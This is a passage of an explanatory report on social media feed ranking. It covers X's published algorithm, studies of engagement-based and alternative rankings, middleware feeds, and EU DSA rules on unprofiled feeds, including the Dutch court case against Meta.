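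It is much harder to learn from the code why Dana saw a particular post, because that depends on the trained model, which X has not released. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists other gaps, including the advertising auction, the way X assembles a user's history, and several severity thresholds that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. X also withheld the instructions it gives to the language models that classify posts, to make them harder to game. That concern is reasonable, since the instructions would help spammers, but some of these models determine whose replies are hidden.

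The unpublished training data may matter more than the unpublished code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, models with different designs trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than models with the same design trained on different data. A bias the model learned from users' behaviour would not appear in the published files.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it. The August release fell short of this promise, and Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that nobody outside X can check the match without the live model.

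Even a perfect copy of the system would leave its effect on people unknown. For that, researchers have to look at real feeds.

### What 806 people thought of their feeds

Angry posts tend to attract more engagement. People may see them because the algorithm ranks them higher, or simply because they follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to separate these explanations and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

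In February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its code, researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ordinary, engagement-based feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter the ten newest tweets by accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including what the tweet's author was feeling, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, participants also answered questions about ideology, hostility, and their view of each political side.

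The next table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

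If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average tweet in the engagement-based feed would be angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed. The engagement-based feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading its tweets (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). GPT-4's ratings of the tweets followed the same pattern.

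The engagement-based feed left readers feeling slightly happier (+0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform tests its rankings for whether people come back.

The last row of the table gives critics of engagement ranking mixed support. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. Yet they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. Over all tweets, though, people preferred the engagement-based feed by a tiny margin, presumably because the ranking did better on non-political tweets. A user who avoids politics might reasonably keep that feed.

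The comparison also tests two changes at once. Twitter's algorithm reorders tweets from accounts a person follows and adds tweets from accounts they don't follow. The chronological feed leaves out the added tweets, so some of the extra anger may come from them rather than from the reordering.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. For example, if a participant wanted more tweets like six of them, was indifferent to nine and did not want more like the other five, the feed would contain all six and a random four of the nine.

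Tweets in the simulated feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell almost entirely because the simulated feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

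Asking users what they want may therefore not be enough to make a feed less hostile, because people may sincerely want to see fewer attacks on themselves and just as many on others. The result also differs from an earlier one about Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference, and not only a reflex that feeds exploit.

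Changing the simulation to break ties in favor of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. In Dana's case, this rule would affect only the four places filled from the nine tweets she felt indifferent about, so it would not remove anything she had asked for.

The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, and about half were there because Twitter had already selected them for engagement. A platform has thousands of candidates per user, which might include civil posts by political opponents that people would be glad to see.

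The audit as a whole has other limits. It recorded feeds at one moment, so it could not detect whether authors gradually learned to write angrier tweets because those did well. Users also follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, which over time makes the chronological feed more like the engagement-based one. Both would make a snapshot understate the long-term effect. The sample was disproportionately young and Democratic, with 53 per cent under 35 and 56 per cent Democrats, compared with 33 and 43 per cent of Twitter users in a national survey. Participants also had to consider every tweet in turn, including many they would normally have scrolled past.

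### Seven weeks on a different feed

Irritation at a tweet may fade within hours, so researchers have to change what people see for longer to find out whether a feed has lasting effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2023.

The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Because X lets users choose between the two, the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help by paying participants to stay on their assigned feed. Of the 6,043 people assigned, 4,965 completed the final survey about seven weeks later. Around 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

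Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 per cent had switched to the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who started with the chronological feed and of turning it off for the rest. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

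| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Chance is unlikely to explain this contrast, because the second experiment had three times as many participants. A shift in political views as large as the first experiment's would almost certainly have shown up.

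Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. In Milli and colleagues' earlier audit, engagement ranking made participants think worse of their opponents, but that was measured just after they read a tweet. The algorithmic feed did change views on particular issues and current events, though these changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. People used X more with the algorithm on, but neither feed measurably affected their well-being.

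### Why turning the algorithm off did not undo its effects

Some participants ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations' share of posts fell from 27 per cent in the chronological feed to 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent and entertainment accounts' share from 42 to 52 per cent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and that of liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent. The conservative share rose more, but the algorithmic feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

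Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people choose to follow. People who had the algorithm turned on began to follow more conservative activists. In chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used the chronological setting throughout. A user who follows an activist the algorithm showed her will keep seeing that activist's posts after she turns the algorithm off.

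This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect when it replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The participants had used algorithmic feeds for years and kept their lists of followed accounts when their feeds changed. The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others, and followed hard news more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the two groups might also differ in ways a survey does not capture, such as how much they like to be in control.

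A user who regrets a feed's effects can only partly undo them by switching to chronological order. The switch reorders posts and removes those from accounts the user doesn't follow, but the user still follows every account the algorithm led them to follow. A better remedy might let people review the accounts they followed because of a recommendation.

The study provides no evidence about X's present ranking, which uses a different model. X could also have changed the algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone.

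### Does the owner shape the ranking?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, but the timing makes it harder to attribute this to Musk's support for conservative causes. An earlier study they cite found that the algorithmic feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, years before Musk bought the company. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. A ranking optimised for engagement could favour one side without anybody intending it, if that side's posts attract more replies.

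Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier published code showed a preference for Musk's posts and contained measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. He thinks the newer system does not need such instructions, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform and that right-wing populists are good at provoking it. This is expert opinion, not an audit finding. A measurement in the code does not by itself increase anyone's reach. If the model has only learned what draws a reaction, the resulting tilt is evidence about the company's objective more than about its owner's politics, although an owner who likes the result has little reason to correct it.

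X has responded to such suspicions by publishing more information. In August, it said that people should be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Along with the code, it began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which shows some users the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts. Antipov reports that the pilot gives summary figures for the past month to a random selection of accounts at least a year old.

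The tool could help someone who believes X is suppressing their posts. It is much less useful for determining whether X promotes its owner, Elon Musk, because users can look up only their own labels, which don't explain why they see someone else's posts so often. Published weights don't settle the question either. Musk's posts draw so much engagement that a formula based on engagement would rank them highly whether or not it was rigged in his favor.

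Researchers would need to distinguish any boost that X's algorithm gives Musk and accounts close to him from reach that results from users' engagement. They could have the live model score the same posts under Musk's name and under the names of accounts with a similar audience and record of engagement. Or they could check whether the reach of accounts close to Musk jumped on the day of a known change to the algorithm, when users' behaviour had not changed. The first test requires access to X's model and the second requires detailed data on reach, and X controls both.

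### What EU law can require of X

The DSA gives regulators and researchers rights to information that X would otherwise not have to share. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first decision that a platform had broken this law, fining X 120 million euros over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The decision did not cover ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended its December 2023 proceedings against X to also cover the risks of the recommender system and of its move to Grok. That investigation was still under way in August, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence.

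Its outcome will probably not depend on whether X publishes its code. Onyx Digital Intelligence reads the law as requiring a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, report how accurate its automated moderation is, and give users reasons when it restricts the visibility of their posts. These duties do not include publishing source code, weights or the instructions for its language models. X has therefore published more about its formula than the law requires, but the Commission has penalised it for obstructing the researchers who could study the formula's effects.

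Both of the studies above show the value of access to a platform's data. Milli and colleagues built their chronological baseline with data they requested through Twitter's interface for outside programs (its API). Soon afterwards, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company ended almost all research through the API, having already dismissed its algorithmic transparency team. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working independently of X, but they write that doing so limited their study. They had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used, and their sample was too small to test reliably which kinds of people the algorithm affects most.

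The DSA also gives researchers a way to obtain non-public data, though the procedure was still being developed in August 2026. A platform can ask for changes to a request if meeting it would create serious security vulnerabilities. X cited security when it withheld the ranking weights in January, then published them seven months later.

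## Experiments with feeds ranked for other goals

Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's help by changing the feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. They have used this method to try feeds that reduce hostility between political parties, favour posts that both sides might like, or follow values that users choose.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to run such experiments. When a volunteer opens X on a computer, X sends the browser a batch of posts. The volunteer's browser extension intercepts the batch and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post for whatever quality the researchers want to promote or demote. The server sorts the posts by score, and the browser displays them in X's usual layout.

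The volunteers keep their own accounts and see mostly the posts they would have seen anyway, which makes the test more realistic than a mock feed in a laboratory. But the extension can only rearrange the posts that X sends and any that the researchers add. X has already picked its posts from a much larger stock, partly for engagement, and the researchers cannot see what it left out. They also cannot change the feed in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

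### Hostile posts moved up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used this method on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign to study affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a language model picked out political posts and checked each for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten posts in the participants' ordinary feeds.

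The study had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, in two experiments. One experiment, with 727 participants, tested the effect of moving hostile posts down the feed. The other, with 529, tested the effect of adding hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. Everyone saw an unchanged feed for three days, and then the extension reordered the feeds of those outside the control groups for seven days. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

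| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| The same, asked while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare a shift of two points with about three years of change in American attitudes. The shift is still small on a 100-point scale, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true gain in warmth from the cleaner feed could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The best reason to believe in the effect is that two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as one would expect if hostile posts cause hostility. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed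 can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

The result is compatible with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no effect on polarisation, although an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre España thought it directly challenged them. Those experiments put feeds in chronological order, removed reshares or political advertisements, or showed people less from sources that shared their views. None of them specifically targeted hostile posts, which can come from any source and appear in any order.

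Reports differ on whether people used X less. The 2024 version found no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the published version, says that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Participants in the 2024 version also liked a smaller share of posts in the cleaner feed, 4.15 per cent compared with 4.96 per cent in the ordinary one, but the gap was small enough to be chance. A longer experiment suggests that the drop in use is real. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks and found that people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. Hiding posts is a stronger measure than demoting them, but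 a platform that demotes hostile posts will probably still be used somewhat less.

Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove anything. But a post's position also strongly affects whether people read it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, varying the order of the posts. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40 per cent, although they rarely named position as a reason. Demoting a post is milder than deleting it, but the author still loses readers, who will seldom realise that the post's position influenced them.

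### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. For example, in a town with equal numbers of drivers and cyclists, a platform could predict how many of each would approve of a post, and would favour posts likely to win approval from both groups.

| Post | Drivers who approve | Cyclists who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
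|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on cyclists | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Report on the bicycle lane | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack first. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which puts the report first and means an author can no longer reach the top by pleasing one group at the expense of the other.

Bridging requires someone to choose which divide counts. If the choice is drivers and cyclists, a post about parked cars blocking the pavement would rank low if it bored most of both groups, even though it might matter enormously to wheelchair users. Bridging also doesn't ensure that a post is true, since both sides can share a mistake.

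### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest test of such ideas so far ran from September 2024 to February 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Judges chose three of the alternatives from entries to a competition among researchers, and the organisers added the two that use Perspective, a Google tool that classifies the tone of comments.

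| Ranking | What it did | Fall in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
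| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about public affairs with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | 0.044 |

Diverse Approval is the closest to the bridging rule for drivers and cyclists, but it used a language model to guess what each side would like. Its weak result therefore gives little evidence of how a ranking based on the approval of real Republicans and Democrats would perform. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names favored posts with a constructive tone, but a compassionate post can still please only one side.

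Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, so this is not quite the same measure as Piccardi's two points. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. The researchers found no change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

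Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes that the researchers had planned to test, and the result passed only the usual threshold, which allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If none of the five rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at that threshold would still have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent success. The effect is certainly small, but it is probably real, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and the result fits with Piccardi's.

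People spent about 19 seconds more a day on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, so the paper's subtitle, which refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", is only partly accurate. The gain on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one even for its own business. Facebook's managers could reasonably read the study as a warning, especially if they judge changes by their effect on use, as they did in 2020.

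### If everyone had the new ranking

An experiment with a few thousand volunteers doesn't change the rest of the platform. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more. It would also apply on phones, users who had become less hostile would share less hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. Their study lasted long enough for users to get used to a new ranking, which they say takes about three months, but people who write posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking that so few users saw.

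Authors could also learn to game the new ranking, as publishers and parties did with Facebook's points for comments. If a classifier rewarded compassion, a campaign could present an attack through a moving personal story. If it rewarded surprising alliances, Republicans could promote a lone Democrat who agreed with them. A platform would have to keep checking whether high-scoring posts still had the qualities it wanted, using raters or surveys that authors could not easily game.

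The results also may not carry over to other services, such as TikTok, which neither experiment covered. Beckwith quotes the political scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who wrote in a commentary on Piccardi's study that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok."

### Good for society or good for the user

People in the treatment groups of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the added posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

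A user might accept that trade for the sake of a calmer country, but might have opened Reddit only to read about gardening. Some people also believe that their political opponents deserve their dislike. An angry but accurate post about a real abuse of power could contain several of the features that Piccardi's classifier detected, and demoting it would protect the abuser. Stray, Baker and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Deciding which conflict is constructive is still a political judgement, and a platform that applied that judgement to everyone would do so without the consent that the volunteers gave.

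Platforms could prefer rankings that help society without measurably harming users. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's reported experience, so it is a better candidate than Add News. Platforms could also let users choose the goal themselves.

### Ranking by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that people can steer by their values. They used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and power. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. As in X's formula, the system multiplies and adds:

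score = Σ (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose Dana weights caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and power at −1. A post about a neighbour who repairs children's bicycles for free might score 5 for caring, 2 for achievement and 0 for power, which gives 5 + 1 − 0 = 6. A developer's boast about a new tower might score 0, 6 and 4, which gives 0 + 3 − 4 = −1. The predicted chance that Dana will click on a post affects the ranking only through X's earlier selection of posts for her feed.

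In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side and were asked which contained more of a value they held strongly. They were right in 76.1 per cent of trials. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the result is consistent with people telling the feeds apart about half the time and guessing otherwise. They recognised feeds ranked by care for nature 90 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

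In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved several. By the same reasoning, people who moved several sliders could see their choices in the feed only about a quarter of the time. This is a serious weakness in a control, because users cannot tell whether it is working.

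Neither experiment tested whether people would rather use the new feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the value-based feeds and in X's own, and concluded that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion goes too far, because a formula that ignores whether a user cares about a post's subject will produce a different order from one built to predict her interest, whatever her values are. For example, someone who wants posts about cycling to be kind may not want to read kind posts about golf.

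### An interview instead of a form

Users can describe a feed in more detail with words than with sliders, but they struggle to do it well. A user who asks for "lighthearted humour" may not have thought about how much sarcasm to allow. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap and tried to close it by using a language model to interview users. The interview covers the feed's purpose, its topics, and the qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome, as well as awkward cases the user may have missed.

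The study's 400 participants each began by writing a description of a feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned them to either the interview or a form with similar guidance, which they filled in on their own. In both cases, a language model used the resulting description to choose and rank real posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Participants then compared the new feed with one built from their first description.

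After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the old one and 23 per cent were neutral. After the form, preferences were split almost evenly. Apparently people needed questions that responded to what they had said, and telling them what to think about was not enough. The interviewer may also have written descriptions that suited the language model doing the ranking, which would improve the feed without helping people understand what they wanted.

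The study compared two custom feeds, so it doesn't show that people would choose either over a platform's usual ranking. It does suggest that YouTube could improve the feeds it now builds from typed requests by asking a few follow-up questions. Participants did not find the interview significantly more tiring or frustrating, though they were paid and had set aside time for the study.

### Whether people choose feeds that flatter them

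If users set the goal, they might ask for a feed that agrees with them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) offer some reassurance in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed from 15 real Facebook posts for an imagined liberal activist, undecided "free thinker" or young conservative. Participants explained which values should guide the feed, then ranked or discarded the posts.

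Participants mentioned accuracy and a balance of views most often, while only five mentioned entertainment. One liberal participant kept conservative news sources in the feed because the imagined reader might want them. The finished feeds favoured trustworthy sources and mixed left and right about as much as a ranking by total engagement did. They resembled that engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds would have.

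Four participants produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two did so deliberately, and one of them reasoned that a company would want to keep people on its site as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, so they picked eye-catching posts. A feed that relies on users' judgement will serve people like them badly unless it also gives them information about sources.

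People may well be more high-minded when they choose for somebody else on a video call with a researcher listening. When Milli and colleagues simulated feeds from what Twitter users wanted for themselves, the feeds were less balanced. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people whose clicks and stated wishes did not conflict in the way the study was looking for, so the sample left out some people who might have been happy with an engagement-based feed. The contrast between the two studies suggests that the wording of the question matters. A service that asks users "What should a fair news feed contain?" will probably get more balanced answers than one that asks about each post in turn.

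### Letting somebody else do the ranking

Most people will never describe their ideal feed in detail, but they might choose one someone else has made. Software that lets them do this is called middleware because it sits between the platform and the user. The platform stores the posts and the connections between people, while a newspaper, charity, company or hobbyist ranks the posts. Middleware goes further than the topic controls on Instagram and YouTube, where the platform still decides how to carry out the user's request.

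Bluesky already works this way. It gives outsiders the access needed to build feeds, and any user can subscribe to the results. People without programming skills can use tools such as Skyfeed and Graze to combine rules about topics, keywords, authors and emotional tone. According to Popowski and colleagues, tens of thousands of custom feeds are available, and some have tens of thousands of users. These figures show that the arrangement is workable, but not how many Bluesky users rely on custom feeds for most of their reading. Popowski and colleagues think the difficulty of describing a good feed is a large part of why custom feeds are not more widespread.

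Bluesky's openness also lets researchers test feeds. MediaCat's *Study* describes an experiment with a Bluesky feed that gave less prominence to the most extreme users without removing any kind of content. People who used it saw fewer toxic posts, and those who had used an engagement-based feed were less accurate about what other users considered normal. Anyone willing to maintain a similar feed could release it to the public.

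On X or Facebook, an independent provider would have to work through a browser extension. The University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team has released its code so others can build their own rankings. But those rankings would not work in phone apps, and the platform could break them by changing how its website delivers posts. A dependable service would need the platform's cooperation or a legal right of access.

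A provider would also need money. Over six months, people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge saw 196 million items in their feeds, or about 21,000 each. A provider with a million such users would have to rank 21 billion items in the same period. It could score a popular post for hostility once and reuse the result for everybody, but a feed based on each person's own description needs a separate judgement for each reader. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller, cheaper model could do this. The advertising revenue would still go to the platform, so the provider would have to charge its users, find a donor or sell advertisements of its own. If it sold advertisements, it would earn more from longer visits, as the platform does.

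Some providers would also learn a lot about their users. With participants' consent, the challenge's extension recorded everything they saw in their feeds and 84 million of their likes, shares and other actions. Someone who installs a similar tool to escape a platform's profiling gives a second organisation much of the same information. The main protection is that users who stop trusting a feed provider can switch to another and keep the same friends, which a student who wants to leave Instagram cannot do.

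## The right to a feed without profiling

Bluesky users can replace the company's ranking with one made by a third party. Two articles of the DSA give people who use Facebook, YouTube or TikTok in the EU a more modest right to refuse a ranking based on a profile of them.

Article 27 covers online platforms in general. It requires them to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", and to explain why users see certain suggestions, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms must give the relative importance of their parameters but need not list every one, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. A platform might say, for instance, that what people have watched counts for more than where they live.

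If a platform offers a choice of rankings, Article 27 also requires a switch that users can reach directly and easily on the screen where the ranking appears. This doesn't affect a small platform with a single ranking. But Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system, so Facebook needs one for its main feed and another for Reels. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), an analysis of what the law means for online advertising, argues that users should also be able to turn off the profiling used to select advertisements.

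Neither article requires the unprofiled option to be the default.

### Where profiling begins

According to the same analysis, Article 38 requires, "roughly speaking", a version that is not personalised. The qualification matters because a feed can differ from person to person without profiling anybody. Legally, a system profiles people only if it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. Suppose a video app offers Dana three alternatives to its usual feed.

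The standard example of a feed without profiling shows a user the newest posts from accounts she follows. Her list of accounts is personal data, but the app merely carries out her instructions and sorts by time. If the app left out accounts whose posts she tends to skip, it would be predicting her interests, which is profiling.

The second shows the most popular videos in her country. This is probably not profiling. Location is on the GDPR's list of personal aspects, but the app uses it only to choose which country's chart to show, and everybody in that country gets the same one. A chart for women of Dana's age in her neighbourhood would be much closer to profiling, because the app would be using facts about her to guess what she likes.

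The third feed starts afresh whenever she opens the app and adapts to what she clicks. After three clips about cycling, it offers another. Deleting the record when she leaves would protect her privacy, but the app would still have used her behaviour to predict her interests. The definition of profiling sets no minimum period, so this probably qualifies if she is logged in. A platform that offered this feed as the only alternative would therefore risk breaking Article 38. The argument would be weaker if the app could not connect the clicks to an identifiable person.

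Article 38 does not require an unprofiled feed to be chronological. Platforms can still rank reliable sources above unreliable ones, because that judgement is about the source and is the same for every reader.

### The switch that kept resetting

In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to the Irish regulator. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sought an urgent order from the Amsterdam District Court (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right to set a chronological feed*). The court ruled on 2 October, four weeks before the Dutch parliamentary elections.

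The court examined Facebook and Instagram screen by screen. The table is based on CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

| Screen | Where users found the unprofiled option | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone app and website | On the same screen, under "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram home on Android, and Reels everywhere | Behind a logo or label, or only after swiping | No |
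| Facebook home | Through a separate menu | No |
| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |
| Comments on both services | On the same screen | Yes |

The court did not accept a search page as a substitute for an unprofiled version of Facebook Reels.

Even when users found the option, Meta put them back on the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. The court reasoned that users choose an unprofiled feed deliberately, so opening another section cannot count as a decision to reverse that choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the judgment's conclusion that having to choose "again and again" leads to "choice fatigue". The court held that these resets also conflicted with Article 25, which bans designs that mislead users or wear them down. It connected the choice of a feed to people's freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections.

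The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to put the missing switches where people could find them. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom 100,000 euros for every day it failed to comply, up to 5 million. The court refused some of the group's other requests, including labels reading "Profiled", pop-ups and fuller explanations of the ranking parameters.

Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would not have had to change anything. Fabbri infers that the company never intended to comply. The evidence does not establish this, because lawyers routinely offer several defences at once. However, Meta's time estimate did prove much too long. It introduced the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the judgment.

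### The appeal and what it left open

On 28 October, the day before the elections, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Dutch voters therefore went to the polls without the changes that Bits of Freedom had sued to get before the vote.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) gave its main judgment on 10 March. By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed with the finding and said it would contest it in full proceedings. The judges ruled mostly on urgency and the penalty. They held that the case was still urgent after the elections because it concerned a continuing breach and users' freedom to gather information.

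The judges also doubled the maximum penalty from 5 million to 10 million euros. At 100,000 euros a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days of non-compliance, and penalties under this order would then stop. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of 100 million euros. It had also argued that the small downward arrow beside "For you" was too obscure, but the judges thought that users would recognise a drop-down menu.

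Bits of Freedom also made a more important complaint, that people who chose the unprofiled feed got a different interface without essential functions. The appeal court did not consider it because the group had not attached any demand to it. Dutch users' choice of feed now stays in place, but there is no ruling on how good the unprofiled feed has to be.

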